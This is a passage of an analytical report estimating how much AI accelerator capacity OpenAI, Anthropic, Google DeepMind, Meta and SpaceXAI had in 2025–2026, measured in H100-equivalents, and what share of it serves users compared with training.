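# Installed inference capacity compared with the largest frontier training clusters

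## What is being compared, and in what units

Companies that develop large AI models run them on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic these models require. The most common are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), but Google and Amazon design their own, called TPU and Trainium. Developers such as OpenAI use these chips mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model does well on a very large body of examples. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, which happens every time a user asks it something. A large training run needs many thousands of chips working together on one model, while inference can be spread across dozens of data centers because each user's request is independent of the others.

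This report compares the sizes of two training runs a firm could carry out: one using all the chips that serve its users, and the largest one possible at its biggest dedicated training site. Estimating the limit on training from the largest known site alone leaves out the many serving chips. The comparison requires a common unit for chips of very different speeds, a decision about which chips to count, and a rule for converting chips into the size of a run.

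### Three uses of one stock of chips

"Training" covers both the final run that produces a named model and the work that comes before it, which includes smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data and training models that are never released. Most outside estimates in this field come from the research organization Epoch AI. Its *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which roughly $500 million went to final runs. At two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took about 12% and 23% of such spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the arithmetic than of the money, because experiments waste more chip time through failed jobs and waiting.

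A developer uses its capacity for serving, experiments and final training runs. Experiments and final runs together make up R&D compute, and the chips serving users at a given time make up the serving fleet. At OpenAI, R&D compute and the serving fleet were roughly equal in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### The H100-equivalent

This report measures capacity in H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the rated speed of the Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. An 8-bit number takes up eight binary digits. Shorter numbers make arithmetic faster but less exact. Any other chip's value in H100e is its rated 8-bit speed divided by the H100's. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations a second,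 counts as 0.66 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which counts as about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100e.

Nvidia's data sheets can be misread in two ways, each of which can throw a figure off by a factor of two. They normally list speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that most work cannot use, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database halves them. The name GB200 strictly refers to a unit with two GPUs, but people in the industry who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 single GPUs. Below, "GB200" means one GPU.

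### From gigawatts to H100e

Developers seldom publish how many chips they use, but OpenAI has published its electrical capacity. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gives this as 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 2025 figure into a number of chips, and readers can follow most of the calculation by hand.

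Capacity in gigawatts can refer to IT power, which is what the computing equipment can draw, or facility power, which adds cooling and other overhead, typically another 20% to 40% at peak. OpenAI did not specify which it meant. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it meant IT power, partly because facility power would imply a surprisingly small fleet of just over a million H100e.

An H100 in a standard server accounts for 1,275 watts of power, or 1,453 after adding 14% for the rest of the computing equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, accounts for 2,090 watts on the same basis but does the work of 2.53 H100s. A megawatt therefore powers about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s and about 1,210 if they are GB200s. OpenAI's 1.9 GW would have powered 1.3 million H100e with only H100s, or 2.3 million with only GB200s.

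The actual figure lies between these, depending on the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases of computing mirrored Nvidia's sales, with a delay for installation. That gives about three chips of the older Hopper generation (the H100 and the closely related H200) for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025. This mix provides 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.8 million H100e in total. The full model also includes some older, slower chips and varies every uncertain input. Its median is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

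OpenAI's spending provides a check on this estimate. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on rented computing in 2025, and dividing its rate of spending at the end of the year by the going price of a chip-hour gives 1.64 million H100e. The two estimates share few inputs and differ by about 6%, which is less than expected given the error range of either.

### What the unit leaves out

H100e measures a chip's rated arithmetic speed. During inference, a chip also has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce each word of an answer, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H200 is essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100, according to IFP, a US policy institute, so both count as 1 H100e. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and reads it at 4.8 terabytes a second rather than 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.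 Nobody can correct the totals for this difference, because Nvidia never published separate sales for the two chips and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales counts them together.

*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, the amount of memory can be the limit even when neither the arithmetic units nor the memory connection is busy. Links between chips are the next bottleneck. Epoch AI has begun to publish an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and links. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

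Number format causes a similar distortion. As far as Epoch AI can tell, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, whereas a deployed model may use 4-bit ones. Nvidia's B200 is rated at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about twice its 8-bit speed, but H100e doesn't reflect the difference.

H100e measures arithmetic speed, so it understates how well newer chips serve models. This matters less here than it would in a study of inference, because the question is what the serving chips could do if they were used for training instead, and arithmetic speed is a better guide to training. The omission of networking matters more. Chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, and those with slow links spend their time waiting, but chips scattered across fifty buildings can have the same H100e total as chips in one tightly networked hall. Friar writes that OpenAI trains its frontier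 models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on lower-cost infrastructure, which suggests that a chip in the serving fleet may be worse for training than its H100e figure implies.

### Which chips to count

This comparison counts the capacity a developer uses, which can differ from the capacity it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used perhaps 1.6 million. The rest served cloud customers and other Google products or was not yet running.

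It is also not entirely clear which chips belong in a company's total. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centers, and the chips it uses for this may increase OpenAI's total by up to a quarter. OpenAI probably cannot reassign those chips to other work, and Epoch AI leaves them out. It includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic because Anthropic pays for them. They make up about a tenth of Anthropic's total, so the two companies' figures are not quite comparable.

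More chips have also been sold than are in operation, because a chip can sit in storage, in transit or in an unfinished data center for months after its maker books the sale. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months, and later that year it said installation took weeks. Makers had sold roughly 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running if the usual delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. The delay makes this much difference because sales have grown so fast that recently sold chips always make up a large share of the total.

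A training cluster is a set of accelerators with links good enough for all of them to work on one run. The usual mistake on the training side is to confuse a cluster with a campus, which is one or more neighbouring data center buildings with a shared owner or operator. When Epoch AI lists campuses, its rule of thumb is that the buildings are less than 10 kilometres apart, and it notes that they may or may not have network links to one another. A cluster can be smaller than its campus or span several campuses. A developer may also use only part of a cluster for a run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would train frontier models there, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 GPUs.

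Finally, capacity is an upper limit on use. Epoch AI's totals count the chips a developer has available, without modeling how busy they are. Average power consumption at large AI data centers is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Even a chip that is busy all day may run at only a fifth of the arithmetic rate listed on its data sheet.

### The size of a run

The size of a training run is the total number of operations that go into it:

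size of run (FLOP) = number of chips × rated speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes to useful arithmetic. A training run on 100,000 H100s at 30% utilization for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, performs 100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 15% utilization, the run would perform half as many FLOP in 90 days, or take twice as long to reach the same total.

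Utilization is the hardest of the four terms to estimate. For its study of training costs, Epoch AI assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. For reinforcement learning, it assumed 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task (rollouts) and learns from their scores. Much of the work is therefore inference, and the arithmetic units are often idle.

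A utilization percentage also depends on which rated speed it is measured against. The European Commission's guidelines on AI models, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, give the example of a model that took 370,000 H100-hours and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That works out at 49% of the H100's rated 16-bit speed, or 25% of its rated 8-bit speed. When chips are counted in H100e, utilization has to be a share of the 8-bit speed, so a run that computes in 16-bit numbers cannot exceed 50%.

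*Training compute thresholds*, a study in a European Union collection on the AI Act, calls this kind of calculation hardware-based and also describes a parameter-based one, which starts from the model. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Another of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, and six times their product is the Commission's figure of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The parameter-based method is convenient for past runs whose details are public, but only the hardware-based method can be used for a run that nobody has carried out.

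### The fleet-to-cluster ratio

The fleet-to-cluster ratio is a firm's serving fleet divided by the largest training cluster it can use, both measured in H100e on the same date. A firm with 600,000 H100e serving users and a largest training cluster of 200,000 H100e has a ratio of 3.

If the pooled fleet ran for as long as the cluster and at the same utilization, its training run would use three times as much compute. At half the cluster's utilization, it would use 1.5 times as much. Both figures assume a coherent run, in which every chip contributes to the same model. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100e could carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time, but these would produce separate models, which can't substitute for one large model.

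It is easy to overlook that the fleet and the cluster must be measured at the same date. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace a fleet doubles in six months, so dividing a December fleet by a June cluster can give a ratio twice as high as it should be. Overlap is harder to deal with, because a developer can serve users from part of its largest cluster, and those chips are then counted in both the fleet and the cluster.

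## How much accelerator capacity each firm has

Outsiders estimate a developer's capacity from its electrical power, its spending on rented computing, or chipmakers' sales. Estimates based on power and spending suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their chips. Google and Meta own most of theirs, so estimates for them start from chipmakers' sales.

### Three ways to estimate a total

The power method gave an estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025. The range around that estimate is wide partly because the power figure is uncertain. OpenAI appears to round to the nearest 0.1 GW, it may have meant facility power, and its figure may be slightly wrong, so Epoch AI lets the true IT power vary from 1.44 to 2.29 GW. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the delay between when a chip is sold and when it starts running. A longer delay means that fewer of Nvidia's newer,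 more efficient Blackwell chips were running by December, so the same electricity supported less computing capacity. Plausible delays, from half a quarter to two quarters, change the total by about 16% in either direction.

The spending method uses annual bills to estimate the number of chips on a single day. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending rose throughout 2025, so the rate in December was well above the year's average. A smooth exponential curve through the two totals puts the December rate at about $24 billion a year. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year, and then by the hourly price of one H100e, gives the number of H100e. The median of 1.64 million corresponds to a price of about $1.70. The same money would rent 2 million H100e at $1.40, or 1.4 million at $2.00. This sensitivity to price helps explain why the spending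 method has the wider range, 1.14 to 2.41 million.

The close match between the two methods for 2025 is partly luck. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the 384,000 from the power method. Epoch AI relies on the power figure for both years because OpenAI disclosed it for a specific date, while the spending method requires assumptions about prices and the pace of growth within the year.

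Chip sales measure how many chips a company has bought, including those not yet running. Google's holdings grew from about 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 4.98 million a year later, or roughly 38% a quarter. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running in December were the ones Google held in September, about 72% of the December total. A delay of half a quarter gives 85%, and a delay of two quarters gives 52%. Epoch AI's model gives a median estimate of 69%, which leaves about 3.4 million H100e in operation. Meta's holdings grew more slowly, so the same delay means a smaller share of its chips were not yet running, and about 74% were in operation.

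There is little detailed evidence on how long chips take to go from sale to operation. Chipmakers book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so the delay can include assembly as well as installation. A fault can also delay a whole generation of chips. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months. Using a single average delay can be misleading even if the average is correct. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which a third of chips start work almost immediately and the rest wait a year. When sales are growing fast, the chips that start promptly make up much of the capacity in use, and an estimate that applies a one-year delay to every chip leaves them out.

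Nvidia's sales provide only a rough check on OpenAI's capacity, because Nvidia sells to cloud companies and doesn't report who rents the chips from them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's 1.74 million would be about 13% of that. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. Companies often make such disclosures when a customer passes 10% of revenue, but Nvidia did not give a percentage.

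### What the cloud companies own

Applying the sales method to Google or Meta requires knowing which chips each company bought. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easy to assign because Google and Amazon kept nearly all of them until 2026. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Nvidia reported for most of 2025 that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data center revenue, but it did not give each provider's share. Epoch AI bases those shares on estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, then checks them against each company's capital spending.

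That check led Epoch AI to raise its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue to about 13%. Analysts had put the share at about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was expanding its AI data centers quickly. Epoch AI puts Microsoft at 21%, Amazon and Google at about 9% each, and Oracle at 7% to 8%. These shares, together with the companies' other chips, give the following totals.

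| Company | Owned at the end of 2025 (H100e) | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | Google DeepMind; cloud customers, including Anthropic; search and advertising |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | Cloud customers, including OpenAI; Microsoft's own products |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | Cloud customers, including Anthropic; Amazon's own products |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | Recommending posts and advertisements; Meta Superintelligence Labs |

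Google leads because of its TPUs, which provide almost 4 million of its H100e (range 3.1 to 4.5 million), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its total is about a quarter of the world's. Together with Oracle, the four companies in the table owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The totals for Meta and Microsoft are slightly low because Epoch AI leaves out the chips they design themselves, which they produce in much smaller numbers than Google and Amazon produce theirs.

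Ownership is a poor indicator of which developer has the most capacity. Meta owned more capacity at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, but Meta's AI laboratory probably had much less available to it. Some chips are also rented more than once. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out to its own customers.

### What the five largest developers used

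The table below gives the capacity available to each developer for research, training and inference. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI developer, known as xAI before SpaceX acquired it.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range, end of 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's power disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Chip sales and an assumed share of Google's chips |
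| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Chip sales and an assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 million | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Known chips at two sites |

The table's SpaceXAI figures come from Epoch AI's announcement of the estimates, which gives a median of 615,000. The accompanying method page gives 635,000, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000. The difference is too small to affect any comparison here.

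Epoch AI (2026) produces the ranges by running each calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs and reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. The ranges are therefore only as reliable as the judgments behind the inputs, some of which are guesses. OpenAI's median is 10% above DeepMind's, but the ranges overlap so much that either could have ranked first. Anthropic was almost certainly behind OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

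SpaceXAI's estimate has the narrowest range because most of its chips were at two sites in and around Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, whose sizes SpaceX has described in some detail. The two sites held at least 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The main uncertainty is whether a second group of chips at Colossus 2 was already running by then, which Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance.

### Why the other ranges are wide

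Google's chief financial officer said that around half of the company's computing for machine learning went to Google Cloud in 2025. This doesn't give DeepMind's share, because both halves include some of its work. The Cloud half includes businesses' paid use of Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models. The internal half includes DeepMind's research and Gemini's consumer products, but also advertising, maps, translation and much else. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind about 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall. The plausible overall share runs from 32% to 67%, which alone makes the high estimate about twice the low one.

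Alphabet's reported spending is some evidence that DeepMind uses a large share of Google's computing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for a category of costs that consists mainly of shared AI research, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion for all research and development. DeepMind probably gets more computing per dollar than OpenAI, because it mostly uses Google's own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin. But Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, and the systems that choose advertisements also need many chips. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's computing. Consumer use of Gemini could bring DeepMind's share above half, which would leave nothing for Google's other internal work if Cloud really has the other half.

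Meta has a similar problem with its recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. These systems now run on large models that need thousands of GPUs to train, and they support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but that category includes ordinary data centers and other costs unrelated to AI. Commentators on a podcast guessed in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the year's additions to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI's median estimate of the laboratory's share was just over half, with a range of 33% to 80% that it called rough and "vibe-sy". Meta had also begun to rent computing from other companies, which probably added about 90,000 H100e but may have added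 none.

Anthropic had not published a power figure for 2025, so the best available number, 1.4 GW, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look short of capacity. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI pointed investors to an analysis suggesting that shortages might have led Anthropic to restrict the release of its model Mythos. Epoch AI therefore allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

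The mix of chips affects the estimate less. Trainium2, the Amazon chip that probably accounted for about half of Anthropic's power, provides about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's Nvidia and Google chips. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million H100e to 1.11 million.

Estimating Anthropic's capacity from its spending gives a smaller total. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, although the memo gives it 74% of OpenAI's power. At the $1.70 an hour implied by OpenAI's figures, the spending method gives Anthropic only about 0.7 million H100e, which is below Epoch AI's range. But Anthropic probably paid less per H100e, because Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, and its spending may have jumped late in the year. A total near 1 million is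 also easier to reconcile with the number of chips at known sites. Two Amazon campuses probably provided Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips, and it also rented large numbers of Nvidia and Google chips.

### The developers' share of the world total

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million in operation worldwide if chips take one quarter to install, or 51% of 12 million if they take two. The 51% figure is too high, though, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half of the world's operational capacity. OpenAI alone had 10% to 15%, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%.

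Much of the remaining capacity serves smaller developers, openly available models, image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems. But the five developers' share is growing. Their combined capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI considers what would happen if two developers with 20% of the world's capacity kept quadrupling theirs every year while the total kept tripling. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Before then, they would run into limits on how fast the whole industry can make chips and build data centers.

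### From the end of 2025 to late 2026

Epoch AI has not published a full set of estimates for 2026. The figures below are rougher than those for 2025, and most are projections.

| Developer | End of 2025 (H100e) | 2026 (H100e) | Status of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 4.3–7 million at year-end | Projection from planned spending and forecast power |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | about 2 million in July–September | Estimate from reported spending |
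| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 4.7 million at year-end | Projection, if its capacity tripled with the world's |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 3 million at year-end | Projection, if its capacity tripled with the world's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | about 1.1 million in mid-2026 | Estimate, before later rentals to other firms |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Applying the spending method to that plan gives a rate of about $83 billion a year by December, which would rent 5.6 million H100e at $1.70 an hour. The price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% by May. If OpenAI paid the higher price for everything, it could rent only 4.3 million, but long contracts probably protect it from much of the increase.

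Power forecasts give somewhat higher totals. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. If the new capacity consists of Blackwell chips, at roughly 1,200 H100e per megawatt, the total would be 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. Epoch AI expects about a fourfold increase in 2026, to roughly 7 million. The conversion from power is becoming less reliable because OpenAI has agreed to use chips from AMD, Amazon and Broadcom, so its purchases will no longer follow the same pattern as Nvidia's sales.

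Anthropic has begun to publish its spending because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. It spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to its prospectus (reported in Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter, including $5.0 billion on short-term rentals, according to a revised version of the filing (Cape Fear Advisors 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Third-quarter spending was well above the reported total for all of 2025, but capacity grew by much less than spending because Anthropic was paying far more for the short-term rentals.

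SpaceX is probably the main source of these expensive rentals. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. The contract doesn't include a price per chip, but one can be estimated from Google's agreement to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October, for 110,000 GPUs. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and Google will pay $4.50 an hour for each H100e. Typical prices on multi-year contracts in August 2025 were $1.30 to $1.60. At $4.50, Anthropic's payments would cover about 380,000 H100e, which is consistent with renting all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

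At these prices, Anthropic's third-quarter spending works out to an average of about 2 million H100e. The $5.0 billion of short-term rentals comes to about 0.5 million H100e at $4.50 an hour, and the other $4.9 billion comes to 1.3 million at $1.70 an hour or 1.6 million at $1.34. Adding up known sites gives a similar total. The 1.19 million H100e from the end of 2025, Colossus 1, and about 200,000 H100e of growth at Amazon's Indiana campus make 1.67 million, before counting part of Colossus 2 and any other new capacity.

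This casts doubt on the outside forecasts for Anthropic, which were also for 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. At Anthropic's 2025 efficiency, that would be 4.3 to 5.2 million H100e, more than double the third-quarter figure. Its later agreements with SpaceX bring the rental to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At $4.50 per H100e-hour, that is about 0.9 million H100e. Scheduled payments on Anthropic's longer-term contracts rise only slightly in the fourth quarter, to $5.2 billion. Together, the SpaceX rental and the longer-term contracts suggest 2.3 to 2.7 million H100e by the end of the year, plus any new leases that begin before then.

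The SpaceX capacity may also be temporary. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice after the initial periods expire in January and March 2027, and Anthropic has said it intends to replace short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity.

SpaceXAI cannot use the chips that SpaceX rents to other developers. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites in mid-2026, and roughly 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI after SpaceX handed over Colossus 1. Since then, Anthropic has rented more and Google's rental has begun. If Anthropic had 0.5 million H100e and Google 0.28 million, SpaceXAI would have about 0.6 million left, not counting chips installed since the summer. That is no more than it had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 alone will reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027.

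SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic, paid SpaceX $5.0 billion that quarter.

There is less evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. The projections in the table assume that each grows as fast as the world total, which Epoch AI expected to roughly triple again in 2026. Google has said that just over half of its computing will go to Cloud in 2026, so the split that limits DeepMind's share has hardly changed. Meta's reported rental contracts from 2025 will total $7 billion to $8 billion a year once fully in effect. At about $1.34 an hour each, that would rent more than 600,000 H100e, a large addition to the laboratory's 1 million if it received all of them.

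The largest reported figures are for capacity that does not yet exist. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI leased the campus in August. Its 10 GW is more than five times the total power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that a smaller agreement in November provides 457 MW of AMD chips over six years. OpenAI forecasts a total in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. It has also raised the long-term computing bill it presents to investors from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

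Anthropic's commitments are similar. Google and Broadcom are to supply it with about 3.5 GW from 2027. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 30, 2026 the company had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Its total commitments had reached $895.4 billion by the time of the revised filing. Cape Fear Advisors found that the contracts for $213.8 billion of that total either allow termination or depend on conditions such as the supplier obtaining financing, buildings or permits. These sums cannot be converted into H100e for 2026 because most of the chips they will pay for have not yet been installed.

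## How much of that capacity serves users

A developer's serving fleet is its total capacity multiplied by its serving share, the fraction of its chips that run models for users. Developers seldom publish this fraction, so most estimates start from financial accounts, which record what a company spent on computing for each purpose. The table multiplies each developer's capacity at the end of 2025 by a best estimate of the share.

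| Developer | Serving share | Plausible range | Serving fleet, end of 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 40–60% | 0.87 million (0.70–1.04) |
| Anthropic | 40% | 35–50% | 0.48 million (0.42–0.60) |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 30–70% | 0.79 million (0.47–1.11) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 15% | 5–40% | 0.15 million (0.05–0.40) |
| SpaceXAI | 20% | 10–40% | 0.12 million (0.06–0.25) |

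The fleet ranges account for uncertainty about the share but not about total capacity. The shares for OpenAI and Anthropic are based on reported spending. DeepMind's is inferred from how Google divides its computing, and the last two are little better than guesses.

### OpenAI

OpenAI spent most of its 2024 computing budget on training and research. Epoch AI reconstructed the budget from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed that it actually spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024. On those figures, inference for users accounted for $1.8 billion of $6.8 billion, or 26%.

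That figure may be a little low. The documents relied on projections for the last quarter, and a later report put inference and hosting at $2.4 billion, which would be 35% of the same total. Neither figure includes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models for its own customers.

By 2025 OpenAI split its compute spending almost evenly between inference and R&D. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) starts from OpenAI's revenue of $13.1 billion and reported gross margin of 33%, which implies that about 67% of revenue went on inference. That is $8.8 billion, or 54% of the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on rented computing. Inference spending had grown almost fivefold in a year, while R&D compute spending had grown from about $5 billion to $7.5 billion.

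The share in December was probably about the same as for the whole year. By then OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of $20 billion, and at the same margin, serving users would have cost $13.4 billion a year. That would be 56% of the company's total computing bill, which was about $24 billion a year.

However, Sevilla and colleagues use 40% elsewhere in the same analysis to divide staff costs between running models and research. If $8.8 billion were 40% of OpenAI's computing costs, the total would be $22 billion, well above the reported figure. They may not have updated the 40% when they raised their estimate of inference costs in March 2026.

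OpenAI's accounts fit the smaller total better. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's reported costs for 2025 at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft. Subtracting Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue (about 20%, or $2.6 billion) leaves roughly $14 billion for everything else OpenAI bought from Microsoft, which is compatible with $16.3 billion of computing from all suppliers. A share of 50% is therefore a reasonable central estimate, with 40% as the low end.

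### Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic spent more on compute for R&D than for serving users in 2025. Epoch AI takes its R&D figure of $4.1 billion from press reports and derives $2.7 billion for inference from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. The two add up to the $6.8 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud computing, and inference is about 40% of that total.

Those reports date from December 2025 and describe projections that Anthropic called optimistic. The company has since published actual figures in the prospectus for its share sale. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, puts compute and infrastructure expense at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Fourth-quarter revenue was about $2.0 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that this was 0.69 times compute expense, which implies an expense of about $3.0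 billion for the quarter. The year's total was therefore $7.3 billion, half a billion more than the press reports suggested.

It isn't clear what the extra half billion paid for. The serving share falls to 37% if it all went to research, and rises to 44% if it went to serving free users, a cost that gross margin may exclude.

### Anthropic in 2026

The same question is much harder to answer for 2026, because revenue grew far faster than computing. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year was $8.945 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The expense covers research as well as serving, so, as Sacra points out, comparing it with revenue doesn't establish a gross margin. But any assumed gross margin implies a serving share. If compute is the only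 cost of serving customers, then:

serving share = (revenue ÷ compute expense) × (1 − gross margin)

With a ratio of 0.69 and a margin of 40%, the formula gives 41% for the fourth quarter of 2025, in line with the estimate for that year. The 2026 results depend heavily on the margin.

| Assumed gross margin | Serving cost, first half of 2026 | Serving share, first half | Serving share, third quarter |
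|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8.1 billion | 91% | 86% |
| 60% | $6.5 billion | 73% | 69% |
| 70% | $4.9 billion | 55% | 52% |
| 80% | $3.3 billion | 36% | 34% |
| 85% | $2.4 billion | 27% | 26% |

Anthropic's margin must have risen a good deal since 2025. At the 2025 margin of 40%, serving users would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half, more than the company spent on all its computing. In the second quarter, revenue was 2.08 times compute expense, so the margin would have been 52% even if all of that expense had gone to serving users and none to research.

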